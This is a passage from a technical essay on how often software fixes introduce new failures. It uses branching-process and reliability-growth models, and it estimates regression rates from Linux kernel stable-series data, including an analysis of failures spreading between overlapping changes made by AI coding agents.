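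The first average was low because the original failures were spread evenly, whereas fix-induced failures concentrate where repairs are most dangerous. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* (Griffin, 2015) describes the same problem in epidemiology. A simple average over types of people is generally wrong if the people more likely to catch a disease also pass it on to more people. In Griffin's malaria model, people who attract more mosquitoes do both, and this variation in biting rates multiplies the reproduction number by one plus the square of the rates' coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean).

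The chance that a chain never ends also depends on where it starts. With several kinds of failure, the single equation for the extinction probability becomes one equation for each kind. For Poisson counts, a failure in the tangled module starts an endless chain with probability 0.67, compared with 0.07 for a failure elsewhere. Most chains that start in the other modules end, so a team that studied only those chains could easily miss the danger.

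One can sometimes detect a supercritical process without calculating an eigenvalue. *Multipartite random graphs with given degrees* (2026) recommends looking for a loop of types in which the product of the average offspring numbers is above one. If the starting failures can lead into such a loop, a chain may never end. In the program with ten modules, each fix in the tangled module introduces an average of 1.5 new failures in that same module, so this module alone makes the process supercritical.

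Longer loops are easier to overlook. In an email filter, each fix that stops one kind of spam might also block an average of 0.5 kinds of legitimate mail, and each fix that restores legitimate mail might let in three new kinds of spam. The anti-spam fixes look safe when measured alone, but each one leads to an average of 1.5 new spam failures two steps later, so the process is supercritical. A process can also be supercritical when the averages around every loop multiply to less than one. For example, if fixing either of two kinds of failure introduces an average of 0.9 failures of each kind, the spectral radius is 1.8.

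### When severe failures are harder to find

Detectability can also vary between kinds of failure. Some bug-finding tools look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Wagner reported that three such tools for Java found 81 percent of the known defects in several projects, but only 22 percent of the most severe and 20 percent of the second most severe. They found between 70 and 88 percent of the less severe defects.

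*An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (Mashhadi et al., 2022) examined severe bugs that static analysis tools missed. In one, a function that should have returned a sum of squared errors instead returned the larger of that value and zero. Mashhadi and colleagues judged these bugs almost impossible to find from source code alone and suggested that testing might work better. One tool, SpotBugs, also rated 70 bugs as less severe than they were.

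Severe failures aren't always harder to find. A crash that stops everyone from working will probably produce complaints within minutes, whereas a slightly wrong total may go unnoticed for years. Mashhadi and colleagues also found that security bugs were severe but mostly not complex. The relationship between severity and detectability depends on who is searching and how.

Multiplying each column of M by the detectability of that kind of failure accounts for such differences. In the example with minor and severe failures, if people find 80 percent of new minor failures and 20 percent of new severe ones (roughly the rates for Wagner's tools), the spectral radius for the known failures is 0.34. A list of 100 minor and 10 severe failures then takes about 184 fixes to clear.

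| New failures | Introduced | Found and fixed | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 91 | 73 | 18 |
| Severe | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The team finds 77 percent of all new failures but misses 80 percent of the severe ones. If severe failures have a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, the undetected failures account for 40 percent of the harm that the fixes could cause. This would be hard to see from the list of known failures, because on average it includes only one new severe failure.

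These calculations treat detectability as fixed, but it can change, for example when a training fix hides a failure or when searchers learn where to look.

### Choosing the weights

The easiest source of weights is the severity score that many teams already assign to each failure. A typical scale has four levels, from a superficial error to a program that doesn't run at all. But the scale only ranks failures, so someone still has to decide whether a failure at the top level matters four times as much as one at the bottom or a million times as much. The scores also vary with the person who assigns them. Memon, in *Faults’ Context Matters*, calls severity ratings highly subjective and points out that a technique's general performance doesn't show whether it finds the most severe faults.

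Another approach is to weight failures by how often users run into them. Wagner cites work by Adams in which the failure probabilities of faults followed a geometric progression, with each a constant fraction of the one before. A few faults therefore cause most of the failures, and many others rarely cause any. However, weighting by frequency alone ignores severity, so a minor failure that affects a thousand people counts for more than a failure that kills one person.

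Weighting by expected cost combines frequency with damage. Wagner's model calculates the expected future cost of a fault by multiplying the probability that it causes a failure in use, the probability that the search misses it, and the cost of the repair and the damage. A severity weight can leave out the probability of a miss, since detectability already covers that. For example, a fault with a 10 percent chance of causing $100 of damage would have a weight of 10, and one with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion would have a weight of 1,000.

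Figures for the damage are hard to obtain. Wagner noted that companies often keep them private to protect their reputations, and that it is often impossible to assign a cost to a single fault. Averages are also sensitive to extreme cases. In Wagner's data on defects repaired after release, removing two outliers reduced the average repair effort from 57 to 27 staff-hours. Excluding outliers makes sense when estimating the cost of a typical repair, but the rare extremes may matter most for total harm.

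Any finite weight may seem too small for a sufficiently grave failure. But an infinite weight makes the expected harm infinite for every process that has any chance of producing the failure, so a one-in-ten chance would look no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance. People accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes whenever they drive a car, so they arguably give those outcomes a finite weight, but they may not be able to state the number or agree on it.

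An alternative is to leave such failures out of the weighted total and set a separate limit on the probability that one ever occurs. Suppose that one fix in 100,000 introduces a failure that could destroy all of a hospital's patient records. Clearing 100 ordinary failures takes an average of 125 fixes at R = 0.2, so the probability of introducing the grave failure is about 1 in 800. At R = 0.9, the same work takes an average of 1,000 fixes and the probability is about 1 in 100. A lower R reduces the risk even if each fix remains just as likely to introduce the grave failure.

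The probability that a fix introduces a grave failure is hard to measure. If a team has made 1,000 fixes without introducing one, it can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 such fixes, and it would have to be sure that it would have noticed any grave failure they introduced.

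## Software models in which debugging introduces faults

The simplest branching model leaves out calendar time, the structure of the program and the review of fixes. Researchers have built debugging models that include some of these, and not all of those models have a threshold at R = 1.

### Reliability growth

A software reliability-growth model uses the number of failures testers have found so far to predict how many remain. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007) point out in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models* that most of these models assume that programmers remove each failure immediately and never introduce another.

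Suppose a program starts with a failures, and testers find each remaining one at a rate of b per week. If m is the average number found and fixed after t weeks, then a − m remain, and

dm/dt = b(a − m).

Ohba and Chou (1989), in *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?*, dealt with fixes that introduce new failures. If each fix introduces R on average, m fixes introduce Rm, so a + Rm − m failures remain and

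dm/dt = b(a + Rm − m).

To solve this, write u for the number remaining, which is a − (1 − R)m. Each fix lowers u by 1 − R on average, so du/dt = −b(1 − R)u. Therefore

u = a e^(−b(1 − R)t) and m = [a/(1 − R)] × [1 − e^(−b(1 − R)t)].

Below the threshold, m approaches a/(1 − R), the same total as in the branching model. The rate of approach is reduced by the factor 1 − R, because testers also have to find the new failures. If a program starts with 100 failures and b is 0.1 per week, getting down to one failure takes 46 weeks when fixes introduce no failures, 58 weeks at R = 0.2, and almost nine years at R = 0.9. At R = 1, the number of remaining failures stays at 100. At R = 1.2, it doubles about every 35 weeks.

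Under these equations, fix-induced failures also matter more towards the end of testing, because the original failures decline as a e^(−bt), faster than the total, and make up a shrinking share of what remains. According to Huang and colleagues, Ohba and Chou found that about 14 percent of the failures removed in their study led to new ones. That makes R about 0.14 if each bad fix introduced one failure. With b still at 0.1, 13 percent of the remaining failures are fix-induced after 10 weeks, and about half after 50 weeks. A program that started with 1,000 failures would have about 14 left after 50 weeks, 7 of them from fixes.

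This is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models* (Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi, 2006), suggesting that most of the failures customers encounter come from repairs made during testing. An R of 0.14 is far below the threshold, but it could still account for many of those failures.

Ohba and Chou's equation describes averages, but Kremer (1983) had already treated debugging as a random process in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*. Many earlier models were death processes, in which the number of failures can only fall. Kremer generalised them to a *birth-death process*, in which the number can also rise.

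Gokhale and colleagues took three possible outcomes of a repair from Kremer's model: the number of failures falls by one, stays the same or rises by one. The number tends towards zero if a fall is more likely than a rise. If every fix removes its target, no change means that the fix introduced one new failure, and a rise means that it introduced two. R is then the probability of no change plus twice the probability of a rise, so R < 1 exactly when a fall is more likely than a rise.

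Suppose that 40 percent of repairs lower the number of failures by one, 10 percent leave it unchanged and 50 percent raise it by one, so that R is 1.1. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) states the classic formula for the chance that such a process ever reaches zero, which here is (0.4/0.5)ⁿ for a program that starts with n failures. A program with one failure has an 80 percent chance of reaching zero, one with ten has an 11 percent chance, and one with a hundred has practically none.

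Kremer also let the failure rate change over time. This doesn't change the threshold, because if testers find failures twice as fast, rises and falls both become twice as frequent. Gokhale and colleagues instead assumed that programmers make repairs at a constant rate. They simulated the repair of 34 known failures and found that the number of failures could grow if repairs were likely enough to increase it. With a constant repair rate, the average number grows linearly rather than exponentially, but the threshold is the same.

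### Why failure counts say little about R

Later researchers varied the rate at which failures enter the program, and some of their models have no threshold in R. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists two models by Yamada in which new failures arrive as testing time passes, regardless of how many fixes anyone makes. The total number of failures ever present in the program grows linearly in one model, as a(1 + αt), and exponentially in the other, as a e^(αt).

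With 100 initial failures, b = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the straight-line version adds one failure a week, and the number remaining settles at 10. In the exponential version, the number remaining falls to about 15 after 42 weeks, then climbs to 25 by week 100, and it would eventually climb for any α above zero. Failures added on a schedule behave like new failures unrelated to fixes, so a team can't use α to judge whether its fixes do more harm than good. A model by Pham, Nordmann and Zhang uses the straight-line version and adds an S-shaped learning curve, which changes the early weeks but not the long-run growth.

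Other models still tie the introduction of failures to fixes. Hou and Kuo, in *Hyper-Geometric Distribution Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging*, let the probability of introducing a failure vary between tests. Kapur, Pham and others, in *A Unified Approach for Developing Software Reliability Growth Models* (2011), distinguished incomplete fixes from fixes that generate new failures. In a model that includes both, the threshold for R is again the probability that a fix works.

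Estimating these rates from a failure count is difficult even if the model is right. In Ohba and Chou's solution, the curve for m depends on a, b and R only through a/(1 − R) and b(1 − R), so programs with different values of these three unknowns can produce exactly the same curve.

| Failures at the start | Rate of finding each, per week | R | Found after 20 weeks | Remaining after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
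| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 86 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 86 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 86 | 1.4 |

All three teams have the same average count every week and about 14 more fixes to make. But the first program contains ten times as many failures as the third, which matters a great deal if the team wants to release it that day.

Incomplete fixes add a further ambiguity. The failure rate formula in *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) uses only the difference between the probability of removing a failure and the probability of introducing one. It therefore gives the same rate for a team that removes its target 90 percent of the time and introduces a failure 10 percent of the time as for a team that removes its target 80 percent of the time and never introduces a failure.

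Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud (1995), in *Mixture models for reliability of software with imperfect debugging*, studied software in which some failures are easier to find than others. They proved that when the probability of introducing a failure is unknown, the average failure count determines the model's parameters only if one assumes a particular form for how the ease of finding failures varies. The full probability distribution of the counts does determine the parameters, but it describes how the counts would vary if many teams debugged identical copies of the program. In practice, one team debugs the program and produces a single failure history.

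Slud (1997), in *Testing for Imperfect Debugging in Software Reliability*, tried to answer the narrower question of whether the introduction probability is zero. The standard large-sample test failed in several important models, including the early Jelinski–Moranda model, in which all failures are equally easy to find.

These results cast doubt on a low estimate of R by Huang and colleagues. They fitted their own model to 19 weeks of tests on a database application with about 1.3 million lines of code, in which programmers removed 328 failures. The fit implied about one new failure per hundred removed, and they concluded that fix-induced failures were a minor effect. But they assumed a constant probability of introducing a failure and a constant rate of finding each one per unit of testing effort. Under those assumptions, the expected curve again depends on only two combinations of the three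 unknowns, so the failure counts alone can't distinguish an R of 0.01 from the 0.14 that Ohba and Chou reported.

With steady testing, the curve levels off if R is below one, rises in a straight line if R equals one, and steepens if R is above one. But adding testers also steepens the curve, and tired or reassigned testers flatten it. Measuring R therefore requires tracing individual failures back to the fixes that caused them.

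### A program that can only break in so many places

Unlike the models above, *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, by Challet and Le Du, limits the number of failures. It divides a program into parts, each with M subparts that either work or don't, so a part can have at most M failures. Users report faulty parts but can't identify the faulty subparts. A programmer handling a report goes through the whole part, repairing each faulty subpart with probability φ and breaking each working one with probability β. A maintainer then compares the old and new versions, with some chance of misjudging each subpart, and accepts the patch if the new version seems to have fewer failures.

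Leave the maintainer aside for now. If k subparts are faulty before a review, an average of (1 − φ)k + β(M − k) are faulty afterwards. This equals k when

k = βM/(φ + β).

With 20 subparts, φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the equilibrium is two faulty subparts. Challet and Le Du's printed equation for the average has φk where their definition of φ requires (1 − φ)k. Their printed equilibrium, βM/(1 + β − φ), gives ten faulty subparts for the same values, and this number would rise as programmers got better at repairs.

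When a part has one faulty subpart, a review breaks an average of 1.9 of the 19 working subparts. These failures all share one part, so the next review repairs most of them together, and a subpart that is already faulty can't break again. The number of failures therefore fluctuates around two. A branching model in which every new failure sat in a separate part would instead give the chain an 82 percent chance of never ending.

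The number of broken subparts eventually fluctuates to zero. At φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a subpart has a 90 percent chance of working after a review, whatever its state before. All 20 subparts of a part therefore work after a given review with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and reaching that state takes about 8 reviews on average. Users then have no failures to report, so programmers stop changing the part. A finite program can therefore become free of failures by chance even when a branching model would predict growth.

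The number of reviews needed rises steeply with the size of the part, from about 3 with 10 subparts to about 68 with 40 and about 38,000 with 100. The process converges at every value of R, but for a large enough part it would take longer than a human lifetime. For these values of φ and β, the number of reviews is about e^(βM), where βM is the average number of subparts that a review of a clean part would break. For the case φ = β, Challet and Le Du derived a time that grows only as M^(3/2), but they noted that this was an underestimate because it ignored the pull back towards the equilibrium.

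Convergence also depends on programmers leaving clean parts alone. If users report imaginary problems and programmers change the code without checking, a clean part with 20 subparts has an 88 percent chance of being faulty after the next review, and no part stays clean permanently.

A perfect maintainer would accept a patch only if it reduced the number of failures, so users would never receive a worse version and every part would eventually be clean. At φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, however, this would not reduce the number of reviews, because each patch still has a 12 percent chance of being completely clean and a part still needs about 8 patches. This may partly explain why, in Challet and Le Du's simulations, better programmers shortened the work considerably, while a better maintainer made much less difference. A maintainer whose judgment is no better than chance only delays patches at random.

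The simulations also compared open-source projects, whose users always run the latest version, with closed-source projects, which release versions at intervals. The time needed to clear the program of bugs rose roughly in proportion to the interval between releases. Soon after each release, users had reported nearly every bug they could find, and programmers had to search on their own until the next release. Closed-source projects could still do better at first, because their programmers worked only on parts that nobody had repaired yet, where there was little working code to break.

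Challet and Le Du then applied the model to a reconstruction of the history of Linux. They estimated the number of programmers from the project's credits file and fitted curves to published estimates of the number of users and the size of the code. They set M to 20 and φ to 0.8, gave the project a maintainer who accepts patches at random, and assumed that all new code arrives completely faulty. With β = 0.05, the number of failures per part fell over time, even when the program suddenly grew. With β = 0.15, it made large upward excursions. (The caption of their graph gives values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 instead.)

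The results differ because a review is less likely to leave a part clean when β is higher. For a part with one faulty subpart and no maintainer, a review does so about 30 percent of the time at β = 0.05 but only about 4 percent at β = 0.15. As new parts keep arriving, programmers at the higher rate fall behind. A growing program therefore has a limit set by how fast its programmers can clear parts, although a program of fixed size has no sharp threshold.

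Challet and Le Du argued that Linux programmers must be better than some minimum standard, since Linux was known to be stable. They did not claim to have measured the programmers' quality. Several of the model's assumptions, including the random maintainer, were deliberately pessimistic. The reconstruction does not estimate R for Linux; an estimate would require records of actual fixes.

### Maintenance that raises the ratio

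In Challet and Le Du's basic model, programmers break working code at the same rate no matter how often they have changed it. Belady and Lehman proposed a law of increasing entropy, under which a program loses structure unless someone works specifically to prevent it. That loss of structure would cause the rise in R that Brooks feared.

Belady and Lehman did not write down an equation for R, but a simple assumption shows what a climb would do. Suppose R starts at R₀ and each fix raises it by a small amount g. The nth fix then changes the number of failures by about R₀ + gn − 1. Adding up these changes, a program that starts with N failures has

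N − (1 − R₀)n + gn²/2

left after n fixes, on average. This falls at first, reaches its lowest point when R equals one, and then rises. The team clears the list only if it gets to zero before the turn, which requires

N < (1 − R₀)²/(2g).

If R₀ = 0.2 and g = 0.001, R reaches one after 800 fixes, and the most failures a team can start with and still clear is 320. A team that starts with 300 clears them in 600 fixes, compared with 375 if R had stayed at 0.2. A team that starts with 400 still has 80 left after 800 fixes. If it continues, it has 400 again after 1,600 fixes, when R is 1.8.

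The second team would find it hard to tell when it crossed the threshold, because the number of failures stays between 80 and 100 from its 600th fix to its 1,000th. A manager could easily conclude that only the hardest failures to fix were left and ask for more effort, which from the 800th fix onwards increases the number of failures.

Fresh failures count toward the same limit. If the program starts clean and five fresh failures arrive each week, R reaches one after 320 of them, or 64 weeks, even if the team fixes everything promptly. Until then, the list of known failures is short and the program looks healthy. Under this assumption, a program that keeps gaining features will eventually cross the threshold unless something lowers R.

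Restructuring the code could lower R. At R = 0.6 with the same g, the team can clear at most 80 more failures. If restructuring brings R back to 0.2, the limit returns to 320. A team with 150 failures at R = 0.6 can't finish by fixing alone, but it can if it restructures first and introduces fewer than 170 failures in doing so. Restructuring can introduce failures because it is also a change to the code. Brooks's remedy of a complete redesign is the extreme case, with the lowest R afterwards and probably the most new failures on the first day.

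Restructuring in smaller, more frequent steps also works. To hold R steady, a team has to lower it by 0.1 for every 100 fixes. But Belady and Lehman's data give no value for g. R might also level off as programmers replace the oldest code, or fall as they add tests.

### Failures that spread between open changes

Challet and Le Du assumed that a failure in one part doesn't affect the others, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. Challet and Lombardoni, in *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures*, dropped this assumption. They mapped which functions call which in Linux, the Mozilla browser, the Apache web server and the MySQL database. They assumed that a function that calls a faulty or affected one has a fixed probability of being affected too.

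A few functions in these programs have very many callers. Callers are distributed so unevenly that, in a large enough network, a malfunction can spread to a substantial share of the program however small the probability of spread, so the threshold is effectively zero. But the affected functions contain no defect, and they recover when someone repairs the faulty one. All of the malfunctions therefore count as a single failure and leave R unchanged.

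Russo modelled failures that multiply by spreading from one change to another. In his billing example, an AI agent copied a mistake from another change into its own, so repairing the other change left the agent's change wrong. Two changes are in *contention* if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. A failure in either change may then spread to the other.

Let q be the probability that a failure crosses a link (earlier, q was the extinction probability). A failure crosses when the second change comes into contact with the faulty code, its author builds the mistake into the change, and tests and reviewers miss the result. If these steps have probabilities of 50, 20 and 50 percent, q is 5 percent.

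The other quantity in the model is κ, the average number of further links that a failure meets after crossing one. Each faulty change then passes its failure to an average of

R = qκ

others, and spread can sustain itself if q exceeds 1/κ. This R counts the changes that catch a failure from any faulty change, whether that change was a fix, a new feature or a tidying-up of old code. It is therefore a different quantity from the number of new failures per fix.

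To find κ, let k be the number of links a change has. A failure that travels along links is more likely to arrive at a change with many of them, so each change counts in proportion to k. After arriving, the failure has k − 1 links left to try. Averaging over all changes gives

κ = (mean of k² − mean of k)/(mean of k).

Russo compared two patterns of ten changes. In a ring, where every change has two links, κ is 1. If instead one large change overlaps with each of nine small ones, the average number of links falls from 2 to 1.8, but κ rises to 4. In a large network with links in these proportions, joined at random, spread could sustain itself once q passed 25 percent, while in the ring-like network it never could. A few changes that overlap with many others can therefore matter more than the average amount of overlap.

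Russo calculated κ from the 33,105 changes by AI agents described earlier, which came from 2,731 public software projects, or repositories. Most repositories had too little overlap for a threshold to exist. Among the 472 that had one, the median was 56 percent, so a failure would have to cross more than half of its links to keep spreading. Thirteen repositories, among the busiest, had thresholds below 5 percent and contained 42.5 percent of all the changes. A single company's coding agent wrote 95.9 percent of the changes in those thirteen, so the result may reflect how people use that product as much as it reflects AI agents in general.

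Whether failures spread in those thirteen repositories depends on q, which Russo tried but failed to measure. He set out to plant failures in twenty pairs of overlapping changes from the historical record and replay them. He reconstructed seventeen of the pairs, but none yielded a valid measurement. A live agent might copy a failure, work around it or repair it, but a replayed change can't react to it.

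The thresholds are also uncertain. Most of the links built up over the seven months of data rather than existing at the same time. One change had 731 links, but no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. The order of events also limits the spread. If changes A, B and C are open one after another, each overlapping the next, a failure can spread from A to C through B but not from C to A. The lowest threshold, 0.35 percent, came from a repository where 96 percent of the overlap involved documentation and files that control automated testing. Both may pass on failures less often than program code does.

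Even close to the threshold, most failures would not spread to other changes. With all the repositories pooled, κ is about 108 and the threshold is 0.93 percent. At q = 0.9 percent, R is 0.97, but a failure that starts in a randomly chosen change reaches fewer than one other change on average, because most changes have few links.

Spread of this kind can push the fixing process past the threshold for convergence even if the spread itself always dies out. Suppose that, on average, each fix introduces 0.2 failures and each of these ends up in five changes that need separate repairs. Each fix then adds an average of one failure to the repair list, as many as it removes, so the list stops shrinking. If each faulty change passes its failure to the same average number of others, this happens when Russo's R reaches 0.8.

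Overloaded reviewers could produce a similar rise in failures. If changes arrive faster than people can check them, more failures get through, whether or not the changes share files. Russo proposed distinguishing the two explanations by comparing repositories with similar review capacity but different patterns of overlap. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra reviewers would relieve an overload, while keeping fewer changes open on the same files, or splitting those files up, would lower κ.

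## Measuring the ratio in the Linux kernel

Challet and Le Du had to assume how often Linux programmers break working code, but the records of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, allow an estimate. Since 2013, developers who fix a bug have added a line to the fix's description, called a Fixes tag, to name the change that introduced the bug.

Part of the kernel's development also consists almost entirely of fixes. New features go into the main version, called *mainline*. For years after a mainline release, maintainers copy later fixes into a *stable series* based on that release and publish them as numbered updates, so 4.4.213 is the 213th update to version 4.4. Nearly every failure that a stable patch introduces is therefore fix-induced, and dividing the number of new failures by the number of patches gives an observed ratio.

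### Tracing regressions through the stable series

In *Revisiting stable-kernel regressions*, Corbet (2020) ran a script over five stable series. For each patch with a Fixes tag, the script checked whether the change named in the tag had itself arrived in a stable update. If so, an earlier stable patch had caused the bug. Patches get new identifiers when maintainers copy them from mainline, so the script had to match the two sets of identifiers. It searched separately for reverts, which undo an earlier patch and usually lack Fixes tags.

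In 4.4.213, the script found 834 such repairs among 14,210 patches. Of the repairs, 232 were in the same update as the patch they repaired, so no released version contained the bug. Corbet subtracted them, which left 602 visible regressions.

Only 36 percent of the patches in that series had tags. If none of the untagged patches repaired a regression, the rate is 602 out of 14,210, or 4.2 percent. If untagged patches repaired regressions as often as tagged ones, the rate is 602 out of the 5,110 tagged patches, or 11.8 percent. Corbet thought the true rate was somewhere in between.

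| Series | Patches | With tags | Repairs of earlier stable patches | In the same update | Visible regressions | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.18 | 2,423 | 61% | 74 | 29 | 45 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 4.19.102 | 11,758 | 48% | 588 | 176 | 412 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 4.14.170 | 15,527 | 43% | 985 | 253 | 732 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| 4.9.213 | 15,647 | 40% | 951 | 229 | 722 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
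| 4.4.213 | 14,210 | 36% | 834 | 232 | 602 | 4.2% | 11.8% |

R counts every failure that a fix introduces, including one caught before release, since removing it still takes another fix. Subtracting the same-update repairs makes sense for measuring what users experience, but estimating R requires including them. Doing so gives a range of 5.9 to 16.3 percent for 4.4.213.

The *pre-release filter* (f) is the share of fix-induced failures that tests or reviewers catch before release. The 232 same-update repairs suggest an f of 28 percent for this series. This estimate omits regressions that developers caught before the patch reached the stable series, which would raise f, and regressions that nobody has found yet, which would lower it.

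The tags also contain errors. A patch that completes an incomplete fix may have a tag that refers to the first attempt, and the script would then wrongly count a regression. Corbet described one change to the kernel's power-management code that was added to the 4.19 series in its second update, removed in the third because it fixed nothing and broke things, and restored in the sixth on request. Two more related patches followed in the 35th. He did not try to decide how many regressions this history should count as.

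One faulty patch can also collect many tags. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) lists a revert that deleted six lines of code and then needed 24 fixes. A reader pointed out that these were probably the same mechanical adjustment in 24 places, which would be at most one failure when counting by defect.

### Regressions that surface late

The newest series in the table has the lowest rate. Corbet considered two explanations equally plausible: maintainers had become better at choosing patches, or people had not yet had time to find the regressions.

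An earlier count shows how much the measured regression rate can grow with time. In 2016, Corbet examined the 4.4 series at 4.4.14, when it contained 1,712 patches. He found 39 repairs of earlier stable patches, 19 of them in the same update. By February 2020, the number of repairs for regressions introduced up to 4.4.14 had risen to 110, still with 19 in the same update. Visible regressions in the same patches had therefore risen from 20 to 91, and the rate from 1.2 to 5.3 percent. The share of regressions apparently caught before release had fallen from 49 to 17 percent.

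To correct for this, let g be the share found so far of all the regressions that anyone will ever find. If regressions have detectability d, then

true rate of released regressions = observed rate/(g × d).

The 5.4 series was only a few months old in February 2020, as the 4.4 series had been in 2016. If regressions in 5.4 surface at the same pace as those in 4.4, Corbet had found about 22 percent (20/91) of the regressions that would be known three and a half years later. Dividing by 0.22 raises the range for 5.4.18 from 1.9–3.0 percent to about 8.5–13.8 percent. If people eventually find 80 percent of all regressions, dividing again by 0.8 gives 10.6–17.3 percent.

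This correction may be too large, because some of the increase from 20 to 91 could come from better record-keeping. In a comment on Corbet's article, Sasha Levin, one of the stable maintainers, reported that 7.3 percent of mainline changes between versions 4.4 and 4.9 had Fixes tags, compared with 15 percent between 5.0 and 5.5. If developers in 2016 tagged their repairs half as often as they did later, the 20 regressions visible that year would correspond to about 41 by the later standard. The share found would then be 45 percent, and the corrected range for 5.4.18 would be 4.1–6.7 percent before any allowance for detectability.

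The correction may also be too small, because people were still finding regressions in those 1,712 patches in 2020. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* fitted curves to the repairs of bugs from 53 mainline releases. On average, 42 percent of the repairs made after a release came within 200 days. After that, the total number of repairs grew roughly as the cube root of time. If the 91 regressions follow the same curve from their fourth year to their twentieth, their number will reach about 160, or 9 percent of the patches. A cube-root curve never levels off, so it gives no final total for calculating g. In practice the total is finite, partly because developers delete old code along with any bugs still in it.

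Some regressions do take that long to find. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 pairs of bugs and repairs from the kernel's history. Half lasted less than about eight months, but the mean was 2.1 years, and 13.5 percent lasted more than five years. These figures cover only bugs that someone has found, so the true lifetimes are longer.

One of the oldest bugs was fix-induced. In 2006, a developer fixed a deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) in the code that lists network connections. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using each connection record and frees the record when the count reaches zero. The fix removed a line that lowered the count, so some records were never freed. Nobody corrected this until August 2025, and reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test in a loop.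 Until then, anyone counting regressions would have classed the 2006 fix as harmless.

Bugs found late have also undermined claims that the kernel as a whole is improving. In 2022, Corbet's plot of bugs introduced and fixed in each mainline release seemed to show fixes overtaking new bugs at about version 5.0. When Corbet repeated the analysis in *Development statistics for 6.17* (2025), the apparent crossover had moved to 5.8 because developers had found more bugs in the intervening versions. These plots include bugs from new features, so they don't measure R, but any recent ratio based on tags is also biased because it omits bugs not yet found.

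### Chains of regressions

Corbet counted single steps, from one fix to the failure it caused. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, looked for longer sequences. They started from reports in the kernel's bug tracker that developers had confirmed as regressions, whether or not a fix had caused them. They searched the reports for phrases such as "first bad commit" to identify the changes responsible. If this search found no responsible change and the repair affected only one file, they traced the lines the repair had altered back to the change that had added them.

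The sample contained 1,579 regression bugs, 1,542 changes that fixed them and 1,148 changes that introduced them. Sixty of the fixes, about 3.9 percent, introduced another bug in the sample.

That figure is probably low. Xiao and colleagues could identify both the cause and the repair for only 1,128 of the bugs. If that were the only gap, and fixes caused the untraced bugs as often as the traced ones, the share would be at most about 5.4 percent. But many kernel developers don't use the bug tracker, so regressions reported only on a mailing list would also be missing from the data. The figure also counts a fix only once even if it caused several bugs.

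One chain involved the graphics translation table, which maps memory for Intel graphics chips. A change intended to work around faulty firmware made the kernel crash when it used table entries that did not exist. The next fix restricted the table to its valid range on two families of chips but used the wrong size for a third, the i830. The fix for the i830 introduced another regression, which a further fix removed. Daniel Vetter, the driver's main developer, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The three bugs took 290 days to clear.

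Such chains are easy to start in hardware code because no developer owns every machine that runs it. Four hardware-related areas, including drivers and power management, accounted for 85.8 percent of the bugs on chains.

Xiao and colleagues found 100 chains, 95 with two bugs and five with three. So when a fix caused a second bug, the fix for that bug caused a third about 5 percent of the time, close to the 3.9 percent for all fixes. This is weak evidence that repairing a fix-induced failure is not much riskier than an ordinary repair.

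The evidence is weak because the chains overlap. Xiao and colleagues counted every path from a first bug to a last one, so a change that fixes four bugs and introduces three creates twelve chains from seven bugs. The 100 chains contain just 133 different bugs, and 24 of the chains lie in a single cluster of 14 bugs, all in the code that handles hardware configuration and power. A single unlucky episode can therefore account for nearly a quarter of the sample, and a margin of error calculated for 100 independent observations would be far too narrow.

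Bugs on chains also took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones, in a comparison based on version 2.6.24. These times run from report to resolution, so they include waiting as well as work. In 71 percent of chains, the first bug was the hardest to fix by this measure. The later regressions can't have caused that difficulty, so hard bugs probably lead to risky fixes.

### What counts as a regression

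In 2018, the kernel developer Guenter Roeck put the regression rate for stable releases at about 0.15 percent. He defined a regression as a bug found after release that developers then had to fix. Gilbert (2018), in *Stable trees and release time*, replied with figures from CoreOS, a version of Linux for servers. CoreOS had shipped 11 kernels from the 4.14 series that year, and five had regressions that affected users and required another update.

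Most of the gap between 0.15 percent and five out of eleven arises because the first figure is a rate per patch, while the second is the share of upgrades that broke something, and each upgrade contains many patches. Gilbert listed six regressions in the five kernels, the last of which was 4.14.55. In Corbet's data, updates to the 4.14 series contained an average of 91 patches, so the 55 updates through 4.14.55 contained about 5,000. Six regressions in 5,000 patches is 0.12 percent, slightly less than Roeck's rate.

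Both figures are far below the 4.7 to 10.9 percent that Corbet calculated for the same series. Gilbert counted only regressions that were serious enough for one distributor to issue an update within a few months. Corbet also counted minor bugs, bugs on rare hardware and about 17 more months of reports.

The CoreOS regressions were few but could be severe. One made some machines accept network data so slowly that they would have downloaded the corrected system at about 300 bytes per second, and CoreOS had to build workarounds into its update service to deliver the fix.

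Viro (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, traced this regression to a patch that the stable maintainers had copied from mainline without the patch directly before it. That earlier patch prevented the problem in mainline, so testing there could not have found the bug. Corbet's method would probably miss it too, because the patch that eventually repaired the stable series was older than the one that broke it and so could not name that patch in a Fixes tag. A patch can therefore be harmless in one version of a program and cause a failure in another, which means R depends on both the fix and the code it is applied to.

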